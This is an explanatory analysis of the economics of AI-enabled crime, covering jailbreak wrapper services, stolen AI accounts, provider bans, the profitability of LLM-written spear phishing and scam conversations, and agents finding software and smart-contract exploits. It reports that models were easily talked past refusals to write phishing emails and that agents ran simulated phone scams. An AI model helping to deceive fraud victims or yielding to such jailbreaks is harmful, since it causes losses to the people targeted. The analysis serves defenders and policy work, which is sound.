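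Lin and colleagues obtained working samples of nine services, but only four of these were still available in March 2024. Three had stopped because OpenAI retired the models they depended on, and two because their websites had shut down. Lin and colleagues attributed none of the five closures to better safeguards.

By June 2026 the market had more sellers but was hardly more reliable. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes volatile prices, with entry-level memberships at a few dozen dollars and professional systems at thousands. Most services still wrap someone else's model. The original WormGPT closed in 2023, and sellers who now use its name often wrap commercial models such as Grok. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that Google found sellers passing off jailbroken public models as their own, including one called Xanthorox.

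The bigger change since 2023 is the trade in ordinary accounts, which Rapid7 treats as a separate market. A buyer with an ordinary account still needs a jailbreak, but finding one for the weaker commercial models can cost less than a few months' subscription to a wrapper service. This limits how much wrapper sellers can charge anyone able to search for jailbreaks themselves.

### When the seller doesn't deliver

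These are advertised prices, and buyers don't always get what the seller promised. Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT and never received access. Some of WormGPT's revenue may therefore have come from customers who got nothing, so even a confirmed payment doesn't prove that a service works. Okta describes a scam in which a seller offered a "created" account with an AI video service for $40 and claimed that it would become a paid membership after the trial. A criminal forum had already banned the seller for defrauding customers.

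Other sellers deliver a worse model than the one they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services had been used in academic research, and tested 24 models sold by three of them. Eleven of the 24 failed a test that compares a model's answers with those of known models. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through the official service, while the resellers' versions scored about 37%. Four of the 17 resellers have since closed. Because criminals can't easily complain, resellers may treat them worse than they treat researchers.

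The expected cost of a first working month is therefore the advertised price divided by the chance that the service works. If half of all sellers deliver nothing, an attacker pays for two first months on average to get one that works. At $60 each, that is $120, more than the cheapest comparable legitimate plan. Each later month costs $60, until the service closes or the provider revokes its keys. Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims discovered the thefts.

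### List prices and spending caps

Raising prices to discourage misuse mostly burdens honest customers and makes theft more attractive. Suppose a provider doubles the price of some amount of usage from $10 to $20, and resellers keep offering the same discount. An honest customer pays $10 more, while an attacker who buys from a reseller at 10% of the list price pays only $1 more. A thief with a stolen key pays nothing more and can resell the key for twice as much.

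A spending cap is better targeted because it limits how much usage a thief can sell. At Poison Claude's rates, $1 million of stolen usage would fetch $50,000 to $150,000. A month's usage on a key capped at $500 a month would fetch $25 to $75, and the key's owner could lose at most $500. OpenAI and Anthropic both let customers set caps.

The cap has to cover the whole account, though, because a limit on the original key would not stop an attacker who creates more keys. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes Google on a group that tried to create additional keys inside its victims' cloud projects and quickly ran up more than $100,000 in charges.

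### The price of a ban

Some sellers offer "guaranteed access", which means that they replace a banned account free of charge, according to LB.ua. Gizmodo's *There's a New Black Market Just for Stolen ChatGPT and Claude Logins* also mentions money-back guarantees and bulk discounts. A guarantee of this kind is insurance against bans, so its price reveals what sellers expect bans to cost:

**cost of a ban ≈ extra price of a guaranteed account ÷ expected number of bans**

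Suppose a seller charges $20 a month for an ordinary account and $26 for one that will be replaced if it is banned, and expects one ban a month for every two accounts. The extra $6 covers an average of half a ban per account, so each ban costs about $12. None of the published reports gives prices for the same account with and without a guarantee, so nobody can yet do this calculation for real accounts. But if a seller offers free replacements with a $6 subscription and still makes a profit, replacements must cost the seller less than $6 per customer per month.

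The price of a replacement can decide whether bans stop a campaign at all. Take the invented campaign from the first section, which reaches 10,000 targets and earns a profit of $2,000. Suppose it sends each target one message and the provider bans each account after 300 messages:

| Price of a replacement account | Added cost per target | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Free, under a guarantee | None | $2,000 |
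| $6 | 2 cents | $1,800 |
| $60 | 20 cents | $0 |
| $200 | 67 cents | Loss of about $4,700 |

The provider catches the attacker equally well in every row. If the price of an account falls from $60 to $6, the provider has to ban accounts after 30 messages instead of 300 to have the same effect.

### What a rising price means

The average price of AI accounts on underground marketplaces more than doubled in 2026, according to SecurityBrief's summary of a September Google report. Either bans or growing demand could have raised prices, so the increase alone doesn't prove that providers' bans are working. If bans were making accounts scarce, sales should have fallen as prices rose.

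The little evidence on sales suggests that growing demand explains the higher prices better than successful bans do. The bot-detection company Kasada says that daily sales of paid AI accounts on the criminal marketplaces it monitors rose from six to 3,845 in the first quarter of 2026, while supply stayed roughly flat. A jump that large may partly reflect a change in what Kasada could see. Google also saw sharp increases in both buyers and sellers, according to ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*.

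The average can also rise because sellers are offering better accounts. Jamie Collier, an adviser in Google's threat intelligence group, said that personal accounts sell for little on criminal forums and company accounts for much more (Infor.pl, *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*). A provider that wants to measure the effect of its bans would do better to track the price gap between guaranteed and ordinary accounts of the same type, rather than the average. Higher demand raises both prices, while more frequent bans should widen the gap.

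## Does a phishing or fraud campaign run with a language model pay?

A phishing or fraud campaign run with a language model probably pays if it reaches thousands of people. Phishing means sending a deceptive message to get someone to click a link, hand over a password or send money. Spear phishing tailors the message to one person, which a language model can now do for a few cents. Researchers know roughly how often people click on such messages, but nobody has measured how often a click earns the attacker money, and whether a campaign pays depends on that rate.

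### The click experiment

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) is the most complete study of a phisher's costs and income. The researchers recruited 101 people, mainly through university campuses and mailing lists, and randomly divided them into four groups. The first group received a generic scam email, and the second received an email written by human experts. For the third group, a program using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet searched the web for each person, compiled a profile and wrote an email based on it. The fourth group received emails from the same program that a person had checked.

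The generic email got 12% of its recipients to click, the experts' email and the automated emails each got 54%, and the automated emails with human checks got 56%. Heiding and colleagues also did the program's job by hand for four targets, which took about 34 minutes per target, two-thirds of it spent on research. The program did the same work for about four cents.

Each group had only about 25 people, so 54% means 13 or 14 clicks. The true rate for the automated emails could be from about 35% to 73%. The participants had agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails" and had given their affiliation and field, which helped the program find the right person. People who hadn't signed up would probably click less often. But 41 of the 101 participants showed no sign of activity after signing up, so the rate among people who read the email may have been higher.

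Safeguards added almost nothing to the cost. The models never refused to research a target, and Heiding and colleagues needed only trivial effort to get round most refusals to write the phishing email. They point out that a good phishing email differs from an honest one only in the sender's intention, so a model that refused more of these requests would also refuse many honest ones.

### From clicks to profit

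To turn clicks into money, Heiding and colleagues use an equation much like the one in the first section:

**profit per target = m·p·q − w·t − C**

Here m is the payoff from a successful attack, p is the chance of a click, and q is the chance that a click leads to a payoff. The wage w is what the attacker could earn in an ordinary job, t is the time spent on each target, and C is the cost of the model and the email domain. The conversion rate in the earlier profit equation corresponds to p times q.

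They set m at $136, an industry estimate. They found no credible figure for q, so they borrowed one from legitimate online businesses, where a median of 2.35% of visitors buy or sign up. Rates range from 0.6% for estate agents to 7.9% for food and drink companies.

For the automated email, the median q gives an income of 0.538 × 0.0235 × $136, or $1.72 per target. Heiding and colleagues allow one minute of the attacker's time, which costs nine cents at the average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour. Using the model costs four cents. The attacker also needs new domains, because spam filters start to block a domain after about 100 emails, and these add one cent. That leaves a profit of $1.58 per target, or about $95 an hour.

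These are their results for an attacker on the Russian wage:

| Type of email | Minutes per target | Hourly profit, q = 0.6% | Hourly profit, q = 2.35% | Hourly profit, q = 7.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 15 | −$5.10 | −$4.00 | −$0.60 |
| Human expert | 30 | −$4.60 | −$2.00 | $6.10 |
| Automated | 1 | $17.90 | $94.80 | $338.60 |
| Automated, with human checks | 4.4 | $4.50 | $36.50 | $137.90 |

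The wage is already deducted, so a negative figure means an ordinary job would pay better, not that the attacker loses cash. At the median q, the expert still takes in about $3.40 an hour, which might be enough for someone who can't find a job. At the average American wage of $34.55, neither kind of manual phishing ever pays better than a job, and automated phishing does only at the median q or above.

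Human checks reduce the profit. They more than quadrupled the time per target but raised the click rate by about two percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Heiding and colleagues also say that automation makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable. The journal version of the study, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), repeats this claim with the same click rates. The profit table shows a ratio that large in only one case, the highest q at the Russian wage. In that case automation earns $338.60 an hour and the expert $6.10, so an attacker who is short of time gains about 55-fold from automation. Per target, automation earns $5.64 and the expert $3.08, so an attacker who is short of fresh targets gains less than twofold.

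### How many targets are enough?

The profit table leaves out the cost of building the program. Heiding and colleagues estimate that the work takes 260 hours, or five hours a week for a year. At $62 an hour, the average wage of an American machine learning engineer, the fixed cost is $16,120.

The simplest way to find the break-even point is to count only the labour that automation saves. At an assumed $20 an hour, 34 minutes of manual work costs $11.33 per target, compared with four cents for the program. The attacker therefore recovers the $16,120 after about 1,430 targets (16,120/(11.33 − 0.04)).

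Heiding and colleagues give a much higher threshold of around 5,000 targets, mainly because they assume lower wages. At $5.47 an hour and 30 minutes per target, a manual email costs $2.74. An automated email still requires a minute of labour plus the cost of the model, so it saves $2.60. Dividing $16,120 by $2.60 gives about 6,200 targets, somewhat more than their rounded figure. Attackers in poor countries therefore have less reason to automate than attackers in rich ones, as long as they can find enough people to write the emails.

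Beating manual work is also a low bar, because manual work may itself lose money. At the median q and 6,200 targets, both methods leave the attacker about $6,300 worse off than an ordinary job would. The campaign has to be larger before automation beats having a job:

| What the attacker wants | Assumptions | Targets needed |
|---|---|---|
| Automation cheaper than manual work | $34.55 an hour, 30 minutes each | about 970 |
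| Automation cheaper than manual work | $20 an hour, 34 minutes each | about 1,430 |
| Automation cheaper than manual work | $5.47 an hour, 30 minutes each | about 6,200 |
| Automation better than an ordinary job | $5.47 an hour, q = 7.9% | 2,859 |
| Automation better than an ordinary job | $5.47 an hour, q = 2.35% | 10,213 |
| Automation better than an ordinary job | $5.47 an hour, q = 0.6% | 54,123 |

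The last three rows assume a Russian phisher and an American engineer. If the phisher built the program at $5.47 an hour, it would cost $1,422 instead of $16,120, and the break-even point at the median q would fall from 10,213 targets to about 900. A programmer that skilled would probably earn more than the average wage, so the real cost should be between the two. An attacker could also reuse the program in later campaigns, or have a coding model write much of it. The $16,120 figure is therefore probably too high for an attacker today.

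A more serious problem is that Heiding and colleagues charge 30 minutes of expert time for every target, although their experts wrote one email and sent it to the whole group. Spread over 25 people, the half-hour costs 11 cents per target. The expert then makes $1.61 per target at the median q, slightly more than the program's $1.58, and doesn't have to pay for the program.

That email offered students and researchers a place on a research project. Heiding and colleagues doubt that one message would work as well on a larger and more varied group, and they are probably right. Automation therefore pays only when the targets differ enough to need separate emails. A criminal who wants to phish the staff of one university can write one good email and send it to everyone.

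Heiding and colleagues also count 15 minutes per recipient for the generic email. Nobody spends that long on bulk spam, so their finding that it never pays follows largely from how they count the time. Their 12% click rate, on the other hand, overstates the return, because they edited the email until every mail program they tested accepted it, and real spam does much worse.

### Earlier estimates

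Two estimates from 2023 put the cost of a scam or phishing email written by a language model at less than two cents. Kang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs*, estimated that a model could write a scam email for between 0.64 and 1.6 cents, compared with up to ten cents for a person. *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (2023) cites an estimate by Hazell of $10 for 1,000 phishing emails. Cheaper models will hardly matter to a phisher, since the model costs only four cents per email and each email brings in $1.72.

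Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023), in *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, calculated how much each click would have to be worth for an attacker whose time costs $100 an hour and who writes to 112 people:

| Method | Total time | Income needed per click |
|---|---|---|
| Generic email, by hand | 15 minutes | $1.17 |
| Spear phishing, by hand | 590 minutes | $13.30 |
| Email by GPT-4 | 5 minutes | $0.25 |
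| Email by GPT-4, with expert guidance | 127 minutes | $4.40 |
| Fully automated spear phishing (forecast) | 15 minutes | $0.34 |

If the 2023 calculation uses the 2024 study's payoff of $136 and median q of 2.35%, a click is worth $3.20. Spear phishing by hand would then lose money and full automation would make money, as in the 2024 results. But the generic email, which is never profitable in the 2024 study, would be comfortably profitable, because the 2023 calculation spreads the 15 minutes over all 112 recipients.

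### Why a click isn't income

A person who clicks on a phishing link still has to enter a password or card number. The attacker then has to use it before anyone notices, and cash out. The fraud can fail at any of these steps, so q has to account for all of them.

The marketing figures are a weak substitute for this. Someone who clicks on a pizza advertisement may well want pizza, while a phishing victim has to stay fooled through every step. A fake login page might still convert more of its visitors than an honest shop, because people hesitate less to type a password than to pay. The real q could therefore be below 0.6% or above 7.9%.

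Heiding and colleagues also leave out the time the attacker spends turning a click into money, and say that this probably makes their profit estimates too high. At the median q, and ignoring the cost of the program, an attacker on the Russian wage could spend 32 minutes on each person who clicks before the profit disappeared, compared with three and a half minutes on the American wage.

This uncertainty makes it hard to say what a model provider's controls would achieve. Suppose each email needs one request and the provider bans an account after 300 requests. At the median q, the attacker makes $1.58 per email, so a replacement account would have to cost more than $470 to make the campaign unprofitable. At the lowest q, the attacker makes 30 cents per email, and $90 would be enough. If accounts cost $6, the provider would have to ban each one after three emails at the median q, or after about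 20 at the lowest. An email provider that blocks the messages, or a bank that reverses the payments, can reduce the attacker's income directly.

Heiding and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet as one such filter, and it flagged 97.25% of 363 phishing emails as suspicious and none of 18 legitimate ones. If every target's inbox had a filter that good, the income from an automated email at the median q would fall from $1.72 to five cents, less than the 14 cents it would cost to send. Even at the highest q, the attacker would profit by only about two cents per email.

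The test is too small to show that such a filter would be practical. With only 18 legitimate emails, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%, which would be too high for practical use. Attackers can also rewrite their emails to get past the filter. In *SoK*, a review of research on phishing with language models, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested ten detectors, and nine did worse on machine-written messages than on human-written ones. The two sets of messages came from different datasets, which may explain part of the gap. But when the researchers rewrote the same 1,600 phishing messages in three ways, the rewriting method alone changed how many the detectors caught.

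Newer studies have done little to narrow the estimate of q. Most of the research that Chen and colleagues reviewed tests whether a message looks convincing, and few studies measure clicks, disclosure or payment. In one experiment they cite, a model held live phone conversations with personalised scripts, and about half of the people called disclosed sensitive information, a third of them despite a clear warning. That rate is much higher than any value of q in the email study, but it measures disclosure in an experiment, not financial loss.

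Chen and colleagues also cite an April 2026 Microsoft report that gives click rates of up to 54% for AI-enabled phishing, against roughly 12% for traditional campaigns. Heiding and colleagues found the same two percentages in 2024. Microsoft's figures probably come from the 101 people in that study, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

### The people who never pay

Many frauds require the scammer to talk to the victim for days or weeks, and most of the people who reply never send any money. *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) uses this fact to explain why scammers tell the story of a Nigerian prince who needs help with his fortune. Nearly everyone has heard that story, so a different one would presumably get more replies.

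Herley argues that scammers don't want replies from everyone. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a correspondence that takes up the scammer's time. People who reply but never pay are false positives, and the time spent on them can cost more than the paying victims bring in. An absurd story puts off nearly everyone except the most credulous, so the scammer spends less time on people who would back out later.

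In an invented example, a believable letter gets 1,000 replies, ten of them from people who will eventually pay $1,000. An absurd letter gets only 100 replies, but seven are from people who will pay. If a person conducts each correspondence, at a cost of $15 in time, the absurd letter is much better. If a model does it for 50 cents, the believable letter wins:

| Letter | Income | Profit at $15 per conversation | Profit at $0.50 per conversation |
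|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | $10,000 | −$5,000 | $9,500 |
| Absurd | $7,000 | $5,500 | $6,950 |

Answering replies is profitable when the share of repliers who will pay exceeds the cost of a conversation divided by the amount each victim pays. If a conversation costs $15 and a victim pays $1,000, more than 1.5% of the people who reply have to pay, but only 1% of those who reply to the believable letter do. If a conversation costs 50 cents, the threshold falls to one in 2,000. The two letters earn the same when a conversation costs $3.33.

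Cheaper conversation therefore saves the scammer money and, in the example, adds three victims who were previously too expensive to pursue. It also weakens scam-baiting, in which volunteers feign interest to waste a scammer's time, because each volunteer now costs this scammer 50 cents instead of $15.

Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, predicted that a single scammer would be able to run hundreds or thousands of cons at once, in any language. *Are You Human?* (2024) makes a similar forecast about pig butchering, in which the scammer builds a relationship with the victim before stealing from them, often through a fake investment. People still ran these scams at the time, but *Are You Human?* cites studies in which models passed as human 40–50% of the time with people who were trying to detect them, which most romance scam victims are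 not doing.

The cost of automated conversation already looks low enough for fraud to pay. Bitdefender describes a test in which researchers had an AI agent carry out several kinds of phone scam, five times each. The most expensive, a bank transfer, took 26 steps, cost $2.51 in model fees and worked once in five attempts. If each failure cost as much as the success, the total cost per successful transfer was $12.55. Stealing Gmail credentials worked three times in five. These rates seem to measure whether the agent could complete all the steps, so they are little help in estimating how many real people would hang up.

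Long conversations carry a higher risk of a ban. A phishing email takes one or two requests, while a month-long romance scam may take hundreds, all with the same victim and moving towards a payment. Bans should therefore hurt romance scams more than phishing, unless the scammer uses an open-weight model. The scammer still needs money mules or some other way to receive the money.

### What fraudsters have taken

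Reported losses suggest that longer scams, such as investment fraud, bring in far more than phishing. The FBI's report on 2025, the first to count AI-related fraud separately, recorded 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI and $893 million in reported losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Investment scams made up $632 million of that, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Phishing that involved language models made up just over $10.3 million, or about 1% of the AI-related total, according to Chen and colleagues, who cite the same FBI report.

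The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $39,900. Across all 1,008,597 complaints, the average was about $20,700, based on PPC Land's figure of $20.877 billion in total losses. The two groups contain different mixes of crimes, so the gap can't be attributed to AI alone. Investment scams, which tend to take large sums from each victim, account for 71% of the AI-related losses but only 41% of all losses. Isolating the effect of AI would require comparing investment scams that used it with investment scams that didn't.

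The FBI's category is also broader than language models, since it includes cloned voices, forged identity documents and fake videos of public figures or relatives. But it misses many cases where a model wrote the messages, because victims can mention AI only if they noticed or suspected it, which they may do with a cloned voice but usually don't with a well-written email. The FBI says the count may be too low.

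Despite their problems, these figures suggest that a scammer can break even with very few successes when each victim loses this much. If a victim loses $39,900 and the scammer keeps a tenth of it after paying mules and accomplices, one victim covers the cost of almost 1,600 automated conversations at $2.51 each. The $136 payoff in the email study would cover 54 such conversations.

These totals record what victims lost. They leave out what the scammers spent and every campaign that earned nothing, so none of them gives a fraudster's return. The journal version of the phishing study cites a 2016 simulation by Konradt and colleagues, which found that phishing was generally so unprofitable that only people with a strong taste for risk would do it. That could still be true of the average phisher, even though a few large operations take millions.

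## When does it pay to attack software with a language model?

Attacking software with a language model pays when the average revenue per program searched exceeds the cost of searching it. In a simulated test from late 2025, searching new smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency) brought in about eight cents more per contract than it cost. The cost of finding a flaw has fallen further in 2026, but researchers still don't know how much criminals earn from flaws in ordinary software.

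### Programs with few users

An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to do something the program's owner doesn't allow. In Carlini and colleagues' equation from the first section, an attack is worth the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit.

In an invented example, an exploit earns an average of $1 for every user of the program. A model makes it much cheaper to attack the small programs, but doesn't help with the popular one, because its makers have already fixed the flaws that a model could find cheaply:

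| Users | Cost by hand | Profit by hand | Cost with a model | Profit with a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $5,000 | −$4,000 | $400 | $600 |
| 10,000 | $12,000 | −$2,000 | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| 10 million | $1 million | $9 million | $1 million | $9 million |

A profit of $600 is small, but far more programs have a thousand users than have ten million. An attacker who could repeat the first attack on 1,000 programs would make $600,000.

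The $400 also has to cover the programs in which the model finds nothing. If searching one program costs $2 and one search in 200 succeeds, each usable flaw costs $400.

### Extortion tailored to the victim

A model can also raise the profit per victim. Ransomware attackers lock a victim's files and demand money to unlock them. They send everyone much the same demand, because it takes too long to read each victim's files and find out what the victim would pay most to protect. A model could read the files for them.

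Suppose an attacker has infected 1,000 computers, and 2% of the owners pay a standard demand of $500. That brings in $10 per computer. Now suppose a model reads all the files and finds something damaging on another 2% of the computers, and half of those owners pay $1,500. That adds $15 per computer, so the attacker loses $5 per computer by having the model read the files if the reading costs $20 per computer, but gains $13 if it costs $2.

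The higher price roughly matches what Carlini and colleagues found in 2025. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the emails of 150 employees of Enron, an energy company whose correspondence is public. The model identified one employee who was having an affair, but processing all the emails cost several thousand dollars, or at least $20 per person.

Simpler searches were closer to being profitable. For $60 to $100, cheaper models found more than 600 passwords in the same emails, about twice as many as a conventional tool found for $1.50. Carlini and colleagues calculate that the model was worth the extra money if a password was worth more than 40 cents. Searching random images from the web was much less promising. Searching a million images cost about $10,000, and they contained 12 real financial documents, or about $833 per document.

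### Were the attacks too expensive?

To test the idea about small programs, Carlini and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet look for flaws in 200 Chrome browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. This cost $270. The model reported flaws in 54 cases, of which 19 were real and three were serious.

They judged the attack "prohibitively expensive", because companies with millions of users pay an average bounty of only $501 for this type of flaw. But the model fees were $90 per serious flaw. Labour probably cost more, since the model couldn't build working exploits and people had to check all 54 reports by hand. At an assumed half-hour per report and $50 an hour, checking would cost $1,350, bringing the total to $540 per serious flaw. An attacker would need to make at least 54 cents per user from an extension with 1,000 users, compared with nine cents if a machine did the checking.

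Machines can now do some of this work. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes a tool that looks for flaws in JavaScript packages and confirms them with working exploits. It cost an average of nine cents per package and five cents per valid exploit. That implies nearly two exploits per package, so the packages must have had far more flaws than packages picked at random would. Five cents is therefore much too low an estimate of what an attacker would pay to find a new flaw. But the result suggests that the labour cost in the 2025 experiment is out of date.

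The attacker's income is harder to check, because nobody in these studies sold or used a flaw in an obscure program. Smart contracts don't have this problem.

### What a search of smart contracts would earn

A smart contract runs on a blockchain, a shared record of transactions kept by many computers. Given the same starting point and the same transactions, every computer gets the same result. As *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) explains, researchers can therefore copy a real blockchain into an isolated environment, test an attack there, and measure how much money it would take. Stolen bank passwords are hard to use because the thief needs money mules. Thieves who exploit smart contracts have less need of them because these thefts are often instant and irreversible.

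Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with Anthropic and the research training programme MATS, tested ten models on 405 smart contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. With up to eight tries each, the models together built working exploits for 207 of the contracts and stole $550.1 million in simulated funds.

Some models' training data may have included accounts of the older thefts. On contracts exploited after the models' training data ended, the best three models succeeded on 19 of 34 and took up to $4.6 million. Two of the 19 flaws accounted for 92% of this money, so the other 17 were worth about $22,000 each on average.

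These totals aren't profits, because the researchers already knew that every contract had a flaw. To include the cost of searching, they ran GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. It found two:

| | Whole search | Per contract searched | Per flaw found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated takings | $3,694 | $1.30 | $1,847 |
| Model fees | $3,476 | $1.22 | $1,738 |
| Profit | $218 | $0.08 | $109 |

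GPT-5 found one flaw in every 1,425 contracts, a return of about 6%. At this cost and average revenue per flaw, an attacker breaks even by finding one in every 1,514.

The Block's headline, *AI agents pose immediate threat to smart contract security, Anthropic says* (2025), is stronger than this result supports. If GPT-5 had missed the larger flaw, worth about $2,500, the search would have lost nearly $2,300. The search found only two flaws, so the long-run average for a search this size could be anywhere from about 0.2 to seven flaws.

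The profit also leaves out the work of building the agent. The 2,849 contracts were the ones worth searching from six months of new contracts on one blockchain, so the attacker couldn't repeat the search on a similar batch the next day. Attackers also compete for the same flaws. Four days after the agent found the smaller flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000.

On the other hand, choosing contracts better could make the search more profitable. Xiao and colleagues had already used simple filters, such as requiring at least $1,000 of tradable funds, to narrow the list from 9.4 million contracts. Searching all 9.4 million at $1.22 each would have cost $11.5 million. Timing also matters, since the larger flaw would have been worth nearly $19,000 a few months earlier.

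With a margin this thin, account bans could stop the search. If a replacement account costs $6, a provider could eliminate the profit by banning each account within 78 contracts. If it costs $60, the limit rises to 784. But bans would do little to stop an attacker who expects to find one of the rare flaws worth millions.

### Do attackers need less money to break even than defenders?

Gervais and Zhou (2025) argue in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* that attacking smart contracts with a language model is profitable. Their agent, A1, can inspect a contract, write an exploit, test it on a copy of the blockchain and revise it up to five times. They tried it with six models on 36 past thefts, running each combination twice. The 432 runs cost $335. A1 reproduced 26 of the thefts and took $9.33 million in simulation, of which $8.59 million came from a single contract.

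To estimate what a continuous search would earn, they use this formula:

**expected profit per contract = ρ·P·S·R − C**

- ρ is the share of contracts with an exploitable flaw.
- P is the chance that A1 finishes before the opportunity has gone.
- S is the chance that it builds a working exploit.
- R is the average takings, counting no exploit as worth more than $20,000.
- C is the cost of the analysis, including $3 for computing infrastructure.

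Gervais and Zhou find that if one contract in 1,000 has a flaw, an attacker breaks even when an exploit is worth $6,000, while a defender breaks even at $60,000. They ask whether this means AI agents inevitably favour attack.

That conclusion seems too strong. At one flaw per 1,000 contracts, an attacker who can steal $6,000 per flaw earns an average of $6 per contract searched. A bounty hunter who receives a tenth of the money at risk would earn only 60 cents, which would produce this tenfold gap. But an owner who checks their own contract avoids the whole loss, which is also worth an average of $6, so owners and attackers break even at the same search cost. Owners could therefore close the gap by paying for the search themselves or offering larger bounties.

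The profit estimates also depend heavily on speed. With OpenAI's o3-pro, the best model Gervais and Zhou tested, A1 had a 46.5% chance of building an exploit in time if it started immediately, and 21% if it started a week late. Gervais and Zhou write that o3-pro remains profitable after a 30-day delay when 0.1% of contracts have a flaw, but their chart caption gives 0.6%. The caption is more plausible, because at 0.1% o3-pro would lose money after only a week's delay. Even if every exploit brought in the full $20,000, the expected income would be 0.001 × 0.21 × $20,000, or $4.20 per contract, which is less than the $6.59 average cost of an o3-pro run with infrastructure.

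More recent tests have confirmed that models can exploit contracts with known flaws, but they don't settle whether looking for new flaws is profitable. In *EvoPoC* (2026), the simulated takings per past incident ranged from nothing to $2.5 million. In *CyberChainBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 took $45.5 million in simulation, and DeepSeek V4, a much cheaper model, took $44.7 million. An attacker who lost access to Claude could have switched to DeepSeek and given up less than 2% of the takings. But a few large thefts can dominate such totals, so the gap could be much wider on other contracts.

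### Why a bounty isn't a criminal price

For software that doesn't hold money, researchers need another way to put a price on flaws. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses bug bounties, the rewards that organisations pay people for reporting flaws. It tests eight AI agents on 40 flaws from 25 real systems, with bounties of between $10 and $30,485. The agents were given three kinds of task: finding a flaw without being told about it, exploiting a flaw they had been told about, and repairing one.

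The best agent at finding flaws, OpenAI's Codex with the o3 model, succeeded on 12.5% of the tasks. It earned the equivalent of $3,720 in bounties for $123 in model fees. Codex with the smaller o4-mini model repaired 90% of the flaws, worth $14,422, for $21. These returns are large partly because Zhang and colleagues chose systems that they knew had flaws worth a bounty. They also spent up to tens of hours setting up each system, which the model fees don't include. A bounty hunter or an attacker would have to pay for many searches that find nothing.

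Zhang and colleagues give totals of $69,508 for repairs and $9,700 for finding flaws. Both totals add up the earnings of all eight agents, so they can count the same bounty up to eight times, although an organisation would pay it only once. The researchers put no dollar value on the exploit tasks, because the harm from an attack is harder to estimate.

A bounty is a poor substitute for that price because it pays for a report that helps the organisation fix the flaw, and the amount depends on the organisation's budget as much as on what a thief could take. Criminals and governments pay for exploits they can use. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, cite a broker that offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone exploits and up to $3 million for Chrome exploits. Three iPhone exploits at the top price would cost more than the roughly $17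 million that Google's bounty programme paid out in 2025.

A broker pays for an exploit that works reliably, goes unnoticed and isn't for sale to anyone else. Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts with Claude Opus 4.6 and got two crude Firefox exploits, or about $2,000 each. But they worked only in a test environment with security features removed, and Firefox's other defences would have stopped them. Pesoli and colleagues therefore warn against treating a bounty, a broker's price and the cost of producing a flaw as the same thing.

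Bounties can still influence an attacker because they offer a safer way to make money from the same flaw. If exploiting a flaw would earn a thief $3,000 but carry an expected penalty of $1,000, a $2,500 bounty pays better.

### The falling price of the same attack

In *The falling cost of a hack*, the security company Xint measured the cost of using language models to find a critical flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The flaw wasn't in the models' training data. In an early test, the best model ran for 25 hours and cost $350 without finding it. In July 2026 a model found it for $43, and in September another found it in 13 minutes for $4.24.

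The price therefore fell about tenfold in two months. The earlier fall is impossible to calculate, because the $350 test produced no result and Xint dates it to both May and "eight months ago". Xint sells automated security testing, so it benefits if customers think attacks are getting cheaper. The figures also come from a single flaw, which may not be typical.

A more basic problem with all prices of this kind is that they leave out failed searches. Xint already knew that the flaw existed, but an attacker has to pay for the searches that fail. Pesoli and colleagues give an example from Anthropic's tests of its Mythos Preview model. The run that found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $50, but Anthropic could not know in advance which run would succeed. The whole campaign of a thousand runs cost just under $20,000. It also found several dozen other flaws, so the average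 cost per finding was at most $833 if "several dozen" means 24, or $417 if it means 48.

Xiao and colleagues' figures have the same limitation. Over four generations of Claude models, the number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by 70.2%, so the same money would buy about 3.4 times as many successful exploits. But in their search of new contracts, 2,847 of the 2,849 runs found nothing. Making successful runs cheaper would hardly change the total cost unless the failed runs became cheaper too.

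An attacker can try more often when each failure costs less. In *Failure got cheap*, the blogger lucavauda argues that the number of attempts an attacker can afford now matters more than the choice of target. If each attempt costs $20 and has a 0.1% chance of success, spending $20,000 gives the attacker a 63% chance of at least one success. At $2 per attempt, the same budget makes success almost certain. These figures assume independent attempts, which lucavauda notes is unrealistic when agents share what they have learned.

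Extra attempts are useless if the model can't do one of the necessary steps. lucavauda cites a government test from July 2026 in which Kimi K3, an open-weight model, failed all 41 attempts at the most serious kind of exploit, running its own code on the target. Leading American models succeeded in 20 of 41. But 41 failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 7%, which would be enough for an attacker who can afford hundreds of attempts.

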